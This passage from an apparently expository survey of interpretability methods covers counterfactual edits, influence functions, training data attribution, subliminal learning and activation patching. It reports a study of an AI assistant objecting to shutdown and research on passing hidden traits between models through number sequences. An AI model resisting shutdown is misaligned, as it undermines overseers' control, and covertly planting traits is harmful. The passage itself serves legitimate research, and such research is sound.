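*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this can fail. If several properties legitimately determine the answer but the editors change only one, the others stay the same while the answer flips, so the training data make them look irrelevant. Looser edits may help, since *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine-written edits, which were freer than the human ones, gave better results on most datasets unlike the training data. Reward models score a language model's answers, often to guide its training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained them on answers that language models had rewritten to make one quality worse.

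### CEBaB and its successors

Edited inputs can also provide the correct answers for testing other explanation methods. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB for this purpose. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambience or noise level became good, bad or unmentioned, for a total of 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and the predictions of BERT, an early Google language model, by 1.90. Service had a larger effect on BERT's predictions than on human ratings, at 1.42 stars compared with 0.98.

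Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing methods could estimate the effect of each edit on the model without seeing the edited review. Their simple baseline was to find another review with the desired combination of properties and use the model's output for that one. It did as well as or better than every dedicated method, including some that work on the model's representations. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because three of the losing methods received neither the direction of the change nor the review's other properties, but this was still a poor result for methods that people were using to explain models.

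In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human editors with GPT-4o. They wrote rules for how properties affect each other, and GPT-4o turned the properties into text. To change a job applicant's gender, they used the rules to recalculate everything that depended on it, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then wrote the new statement from the same template and background details as the old one. They tested eight methods on five models and three datasets. The best method again searched for a similar existing text, this time using the representations of a model trained on the task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time.

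Edits written directly by a language model did worse, with an error of 0.55 and the right order only 49% of the time. Earlier work had found the opposite on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at imitating human editors, who wrote CEBaB's reference texts. The two datasets may also measure different things. LIBERTy's effect of gender includes its effect through education, whereas someone checking for discrimination would probably want to keep education fixed. An edit that changes only the names and pronouns could therefore work well as a check for discrimination but give a poor estimate of the effect LIBERTy uses.

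Others look for unknown influences using edits written by a language model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had a language model propose properties that might affect hiring, loan or university admission decisions, then write two versions of each application, one with more of the property and one with less. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions. When they gave a model secret biases through its instructions, their method detected 85% of those biases.

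### Edits that change two things

Any edit that changes a property of a text also changes its words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier study that reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

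Counting flips can hide a bias, however. Suppose that paraphrasing 1,000 loan applications flips 140 decisions, 70 in each direction, while changing the applicant's gender also flips 140, 100 of them from rejection to approval. The flip rates are the same, but changing the gender raises the approval rate by 6 percentage points, while paraphrasing leaves it unchanged. Arcuschin and colleagues compare the numbers of flips in each direction, so random sensitivity to wording should mostly cancel out, but an accidental change that consistently favours one side would not. They therefore used a language model to check for such changes, and it rejected 42% of the proposed properties. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some bad edits probably got through.

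Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead try to cancel the accidental changes by rewriting twice. GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when asked to change something else. To test whether this affects the results, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should be irrelevant to a reward model. One such review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which had typos, correctly gives an effect of 0.

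The proof that the second rewrite cancels the error from accidental changes assumes that these changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the property's effect. If GPT-4o made reviews more formal when turning them positive but not when turning them negative, the second rewrite wouldn't cancel the error.

### Unnatural inputs and redundant cues

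Like deleting words, searching for the smallest change can produce unfamiliar inputs, because the basic method doesn't keep the result realistic. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) address this for images by generating a realistic version of the image that belongs to another class. They then copy regions from the original into it to find the smallest region that restores the original classification. This requires a separate image generator for each pair of classes, and the hybrid images might still look odd where the pieces meet.

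Language models can make fluent edits that still combine facts implausibly. One loan applicant in Arcuschin and colleagues' study was a Hindu called Miguel Garcia. Some implausibility is unavoidable, because separating the effects of two properties that usually occur together requires inputs in which they don't, and such inputs are rare in the model's training data.

Redundancy can also hide an effect, as with the two switches wired to one lamp. Suppose that "The fish made me ill, and a rat ran over my foot" gets 1.1 stars (these numbers are also invented). Making the fish delicious adds 0.1, removing the rat adds 0.2, and doing both adds 3.0. Similarly, changing the first name in a job application but leaving "he" in the text might hide an effect of gender.

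The remedy is to edit the cues together, as Matton and colleagues suggest for correlated properties that their own method misses. But, as with Shapley values, the combinations soon become too numerous to test, so in practice researchers have to guess which cues could substitute for each other.

### Effects that hold only for the inputs tested

The average effect of 1.0 star in the first table would be smaller if more of the reviews mentioned food poisoning. The direction of the edits can also matter. Reber and colleagues found that making helpful answers unhelpful can change a reward model's score by a very different amount than making unhelpful answers helpful.

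Such differences can make a safety test misleading. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model to avoid bias could eliminate demographic gaps in hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that this instruction stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

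Testing in several realistic settings makes a result more convincing. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the gender and race effects they detected always favoured women and minorities across all three tasks, while preferences for Spanish fluency or formal writing did not consistently carry over from task to task. Testing every input is possible only in tiny problems like those of Mayne and colleagues. With ordinary prompts, some inputs will always go untested, and the effect might be different on them.

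### From the input to the mechanism

Despite these problems, a careful edit gives the strongest evidence about which property of an input matters. The researcher chooses the change, keeps the weights and the rest of the input fixed, and measures the resulting output instead of estimating it. If the model's answers vary at random, she can run both versions many times.

Like an attribution score, the result doesn't show which components carry the effect. GPT-3.5's preference for the female nurse might depend on a few attention heads that respond to the word "woman", or on small contributions from hundreds of components. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) states that its explanations from edited prompts don't cover the internal computation or the training data. To find the components, researchers can run the model on both inputs in a pair and swap internal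 activity between the two runs.

It is just as uncertain how an effect arose in training. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less sensitive to race, gender and age in job applications than the three models they had trained on the task. They believe that developers reduced this sensitivity in the later stages of training. This is plausible, but a general reduction is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's results in interviews about workplace violence, where it was more sensitive to race than any of the other four models. Editing more inputs could show how widespread the pattern is, but testing the explanation would require training the model differently.

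## What can training data attribution tell us?

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a behaviour of the trained model. Each score is meant to estimate how that behaviour would differ if the developers had left the example out of the training set.

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly. A researcher trains the model again without the example and measures how much an output changes, such as the probability of "Mary". Testing every sentence in a corpus of two million would take two million training runs. Even that may not be enough, because two runs on the same data with different starting weights or a different order of examples produce somewhat different models, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of one sentence. Most methods therefore estimate the effect, either from models trained on random parts of the data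 or from the gradients of a single trained model.

### Influence functions

Suppose a model learns a single number, the one with the smallest average squared distance from four training examples: 1, 2, 3 and 10. That number is their mean, 4. Without the 10 it would be 2, so the true effect of removing the 10 is −2.

An influence function estimates this effect from the trained model alone. It measures how fast the mean changes when the 10 counts slightly less, and assumes that this rate stays the same until the 10 counts for nothing. This gives a change of −1.5. The estimate is too small because the mean falls faster as the 10 loses weight and the other numbers make up more of the total weight.

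In this model the estimate is three quarters of the true effect for each of the four examples, so it ranks them correctly. With a million examples, the error for any one of them would be negligible. Estimating the effect of removing a group is harder. Removing both the 3 and the 10 changes the mean by −2.5, but their separate estimates of +0.25 and −1.5 add up to only −1.25.

For a model with many weights, the estimated change in some quantity f when training example z is removed from a set of N examples is

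f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/N) × ∇f<sup>⊤</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and ∇f is the gradient of f. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. If the loss in the example above is half the squared distance, then ∇L for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H and ∇f are both 1. The formula therefore gives −6/4 = −1.5. The quantity f can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights, including the activity of a single attention head.

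The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. Removing one example barely moves the weights in a direction where the average loss rises steeply, but it can move them a long way in a direction where the loss is flat. For example, if the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the example's gradient is the same in both, the formula predicts that the weights will move 100 times as far in the second direction.

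The formula assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard fix, which replaces H with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature and adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With this fix, the scores approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example slightly better or worse, with a penalty for changing its weights or its other outputs, which is not the same as training without the example from the start.

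The matrix is also too large to compute. One layer of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and has about 2.4 million weights, so its share of the matrix alone would have 5.6 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. For a single token, the gradient for each weight in a layer is the product of one input to the layer and the gradient at one of its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two factors as statistically independent, so it needs only a 768 × 768 matrix for the inputs and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for the outputs, or about 10 million entries. The two matrices define a set of directions in the space of weights. The eigenvalue correction measures how much the gradients vary along each direction and uses those values instead of the ones implied by independence.

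For each query, the researcher multiplies ∇f by the inverse matrix once and compares the result with the gradient of every training example, without retraining the model.

### Duplicates and datamodels

Leave-one-out retraining scores each training example by the effect of removing it alone, so it fails on redundant data, where the remaining examples can produce the same output. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the two examples closest to a new photo are identical pictures labelled "cat", and the next closest are all labelled "dog". Removing either copy leaves the other, so the answer is still "cat" and both copies get a score of 0, even though removing both changes the answer to "dog".

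A datamodel avoids this by removing many examples at once. The researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data, then fits a weighted sum that predicts a model's output from the examples in its subset. If every subset keeps a random half of the examples, including either copy of the cat raises the chance of the answer "cat" from ½ to 1. The best fit is ¼ plus ½ for each copy present, which gives both copies credit. But a weighted sum can't represent that one copy is enough, so it predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two copies, when the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

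Sums nevertheless work well for some real networks. *Datamodels* (2022) fitted one for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used them to predict the outputs of networks trained on new subsets. The predictions were accurate, but they were compared with the average output of 100 networks per subset, which removes most of the randomness of training. Training language models repeatedly takes much more computation, so TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient but roughly preserves how similar different gradients are. It then scores the examples with a version of the influence formula.

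### How well do the scores predict retraining?

The linear datamodelling score tests any of these methods against retrained models. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and record an output of each. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, so it does not measure the size of the effects. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence estimates rank all six possible pairs correctly by mean and would get a perfect score of 1, even though the estimated effect of removing 10 is −1.5 and the true effect is −2.

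Attribution is much harder for real language models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on GPT-2 small with a training set of about 230,000 Wikipedia passages. Their own method, also called LoRIF, compresses the gradients and approximates the Hessian, as do LoGRA and TrackStar. GradDot compares compressed gradients without a Hessian, and RepSim compares the model's representations of two texts.

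| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| GradDot | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Leaving out the Hessian removes most of the predictive value. Similarity of representations has almost no predictive value here, so the model can represent a training text and the query similarly even if the text had little influence on the output. Even the best score is modest, although chance differences between training runs probably keep any method's score well below 1.

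This test concerns large groups of examples. Li and colleagues also tested single examples, on a small task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time, averaged each effect over 50 random seeds, and compared the results with the scores. The average correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. The effect of removing one example from a corpus of millions would be even harder to measure or predict, because each example is a smaller share of the total.

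### Influential texts in large models

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters (weights). Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. One of them, about Israeli politics, contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

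Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so typical outputs were not copies of a handful of passages. However, a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a text that mentions Paris first and France second should therefore have little influence.

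These readings of the lists are plausible, but the lists have gaps. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and considered only the weights in the MLP blocks. Their scores also didn't cover the further training that the assistant in the dialogue received after its initial training on text. They checked their estimates against the modified question about adjusting a finished model, and left open how well the answer to that question reflects what happens during training.

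### Two tests with retrained language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training examples that influence functions score highly contain what a model needs to learn a grammatical pattern or a fact. For each of four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with every sentence containing the pattern removed. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had probably learned the preference from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. They did the same for facts, such as the capital of Poland, by removing sentences that mention both the country and the city. The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

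For each test sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. In the best cases, 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for "there are few cars", 51% for two other patterns and 30% for "himself". Simple keyword search got 100% for "himself", since searching for the word is enough. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names. This is far better than chance, since few of the about five million sentences searched mention both, but most of a typical list still doesn't contain the fact. On Wikipedia, one method's top-ten lists included many fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to how they rescaled gradients, which increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

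Many facts a model knows may not trace back to particular sentences in its training data. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. After the filtering, a new model failed on only 261 of those. The filters probably missed some sentences, and removing a city can make a multiple-choice question easier by eliminating a wrong answer. But models probably also infer some facts from indirect evidence.

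The same question arises for grammar. Many of the high-scoring sentences without the pattern were related to it, like "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". The labels alone can't show whether the method ranked these sentences highly by mistake or the model really learned from them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, settled this by removing such sentences from the training data. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the 2.4 million sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by influence and selected the top 60,000 that did not contain the pattern. They trained new models without those sentences and compared them with models trained without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Every new model started from the same weights as the original and received the remaining sentences in the same order, which removes much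 of the randomness that makes single retraining runs hard to interpret.

In all, they retrained 270 small models with 67 million parameters each. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting weights. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's. The influential sentences often shared structure with the pattern. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the models match "themselves" to its subject in sentences with a more complicated subject.

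This is probably the best evidence so far that influence functions find real causes in language models. It applies to groups of 60,000 sentences and doesn't validate the score of any single sentence. Dai and colleagues also caution that the scores don't predict how large the loss will be and may miss sentences that matter only together. The largest losses were mostly for patterns the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so part of the loss may reflect unstable preferences about the test's templates.

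Retraining provides evidence only about the origin of the preference. Like editing the input, it does not show which components of the trained model match "themselves" to its subject.

### Different methods, different lists

Retraining a large model to test an attribution method is rarely possible, so agreement between different methods would be some reassurance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods. Four use gradients, three use the model's internal activity, two use the representations of a separate language model, and three use shared words. They fine-tuned (trained further) seven models on each of five tasks and scored 1,000 training documents with each method.

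Agreement between the four families was low, and this held across models. Schoenegger and Roth describe agreement within families as moderate, but the rankings clearly matched only for the two methods that use a separate language model. The rankings from influence functions and plain gradient similarity were almost uncorrelated, although both methods start from the same gradients.

Schoenegger and Roth also used a more lenient test. For random pairs of documents, they checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Influence functions and gradient similarity did well on this test, and they conclude that methods in one family can partly replace each other. However, the test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so the prediction would be perfect even if one method's ranking were the exact reverse of the other's.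 High predictability with almost no average correlation might therefore mean that the two rankings agree on some queries and are reversed on others. In that case, high predictability would be a poor reason to substitute one method for the other.

Because the methods give different results, a list of "the most influential documents" depends heavily on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make, for example about whose work a model relied on. The differences don't show which method is wrong, and they didn't compare the scores with retrained models.

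### Costs and access

The methods that performed best when checked against retraining also need the most computing resources. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check 15 grammatical patterns in small models. Influence functions avoid retraining but need a gradient for every training example, and each gradient is as large as the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives the size of each gradient as 62.4 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters. Storing the gradients of a million examples would take over 60 million GB.

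Compression makes it manageable to store gradients for many training examples. Heo and colleagues reduce each gradient to about 116 KB by keeping only the most informative directions and storing one bit for each, so a million examples need 116 GB plus some shared data. Li and colleagues built a searchable index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters, and could answer 1,000 queries in about 14 minutes.

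But retraining such models hundreds of times is too expensive, so the evidence that the scores are right gets weaker as the models get larger. Heo and colleagues measured how closely their compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's rankings, which is useful only to the extent that EK-FAC is right. Li and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model one more training step on the top examples, which made the output in question slightly more probable. They also asked another language model to rate the relevance of the top example from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.9. But the results for RepSim suggest that a relevant example is not necessarily influential.

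Access to the training data is another obstacle, and retraining also requires the developer's training procedure. Sindlinger and colleagues and Dai and colleagues trained their own small models, while Li and colleagues and Heo and colleagues used open models such as OLMo and public fine-tuning data for their larger tests. Someone with only the training data can still search it for shared words, which takes little compute but shows only an association.

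### Traits that are invisible in the data

All of this assumes that a person who finds the responsible examples will recognise what the model learned from them. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this assumption can fail, and called the phenomenon subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. A "teacher" model is told "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model is fine-tuned on these continuations, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats.

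According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let g be the gradient of some output at the starting weights. For small changes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by g·Δ. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The dot product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of (g·Δ)², which can't be negative. So whatever the output is about, imitating it never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. If the two models start from different weights, g differs between them and the argument no longer applies.

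Several studies took this to mean that a shared starting point is necessary, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a separate argument for the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues have found exceptions. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming it. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models.

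| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger in Pythia but isn't required. The largest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

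Filtering the data for mentions of the trait offers little protection, because the data contains none. In some cases the signal may be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and these still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger models, however, found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Someone who compared the frequencies with those from an ordinary model might notice something unusual, but could not tell from the numbers that the preference was for cats.

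Influence functions might locate the source better, since they compare gradients rather than the meaning of texts. They could in principle give the number sequences high scores for the answer "cat", but a researcher who looked up the top example would find only a list of numbers. The data can also be so redundant that leaving out any single text would change almost nothing. In a variant where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the effect of 20,000 distinct texts by reusing a few hundred many times.

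Inspecting the trained model may reveal more about traits acquired through subliminal learning than reading every training example. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the effect in two models to a single vector that the student learns to add to its internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait without using the training data, by checking which words the changes in the student's weights favour.

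## What do attention heads tell us?

In GPT-2 small, only attention heads move information between tokens. So if replacing the second "John" in the prompt with "Mary" changes the name the model predicts after "to", at least one head must have moved information about the change to that last position. Researchers have looked for such heads by checking which words each head attends to, and by interfering with heads and measuring the effect on the output.

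### How a head computes its output

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In GPT-2 small, each of these is a vector of 64 numbers. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

a<sub>ij</sub> = softmax<sub>j</sub>(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d)

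Here d is the length of the vectors. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>

where v<sub>j</sub> is the value at position j and W<sub>O</sub> is a fourth learned matrix, which converts the mixture back to the full length of the stream.

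Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what the head writes. Attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so a high weight need not mean a large effect. Suppose a head at the last word "to" has an attention score of 2.2 for "store" and 0 for "Mary", and ignores everything else. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that, at full weight, the value at "store" would add 0.1 to the model's score for the answer "Mary", and the value at "Mary" would add 5. Then "store" contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "Mary" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A picture of the weights would highlight "store", although "Mary" contributes more than five times as much.

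The weights also refer to positions, not words. In later layers, the vector at "store" may contain information that earlier heads moved there from other words.

### The dispute over attention weights

By 2019, researchers often displayed attention weights as a heatmap over a text and presented the heatmap as the reason for the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. Their models each had a single attention layer. They first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the effect of deleting it, which are two other measures of the word's importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was only 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that represents each word independently of its neighbours.

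Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so neither set of weights explains it. The main exception was a model that detects diabetes in hospital records. Changing the weights for a diabetic patient usually did change its prediction, probably because a few words in those records determine the prediction.

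Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem comes from how a BiLSTM represents words. Its vector for "was" can include information about "waste", so moving attention weight from one word to the other may change the model's output very little.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

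They also ran their own tests, first forcing a model to weight all words equally. It did almost as well at sorting news articles by topic (0.960 compared with 0.964, where 1 is perfect), so such datasets are of little use for studying attention. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they trained a model to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately, to see which helped it most.

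| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The imitating model's weights were much less useful on every task except anaemia. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that a model can make the same predictions with different attention, which is a problem for anyone seeking a single true explanation of a prediction. How easy it is to find such a model seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports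 that the same training method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence implies another.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say the dispute led researchers to turn from looking at attention to removing heads. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving it by separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, and by arguing that faithfulness requires causal intervention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 paper does draw that distinction, but the argument for intervention mostly came later, and the paper's own tests all relied on training new models.

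### Attention in recent language models

Newer studies of transformers also find that average attention is a poor guide to behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the prompts where failure was most likely, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of intervention. The one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, though this comparison covers only 36 matched cases.

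Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly changed the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to their scores in every head, just before the softmax. At a distance of five tokens, this raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. It did not significantly improve GPT-2 or a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got up to 5 points worse, but this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

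The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Dangal and Shakya don't specify a separate measure of the models' predictions for it, and they report the results as changes in "degradation", their term for the decline in attention with distance. Their clearest comparison also suggests that this decline predicts how well a model retrieves facts from a text, although they argue that it doesn't. Attention declined less in OPT-1.3B than in the smaller Llama model, and OPT-1.3B was better at retrieval, scoring 84% compared with 58.5% at a distance of 80 tokens.

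All three studies average over many heads, which could hide a few whose attention matters a great deal. Finding them requires testing heads individually.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test is ablation, which removes a head's output and measures how the model's output changes. Setting the head's output to zero can be misleading, because later components may rely on its average value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that those positions contain names.

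Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another, and it takes three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses an edited one, for example with "Mary" in place of the second "John". In the patched run, the researcher gives the model one of these prompts again but replaces the head's output with the output saved from the other prompt.

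A common measure of the result is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose this is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it to −2. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, gives the share of the behaviour that a patch restores as

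(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 25% here. A patch that merely disrupts the model can also get a good result. If it makes the model indifferent between the two names, the difference rises to 0 and the formula gives 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because raising a word's score by 2 can add 1 or 40 percentage points to its probability, depending on where it started.

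The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean activity is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results can differ when the output depends on two components.

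| How the output depends on A and B | Denoising one of them | Noising one of them |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because the other is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because the other still works |

Noising, like ablation, can miss redundant components, and denoising can miss components that work only together. A head can also be "sufficient" in this sense without being able to produce the answer on its own. If a late head combines the results of ten earlier ones, its clean output already contains their work, so copying that output alone may restore the answer.

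### Patching depends on the choice of prompts

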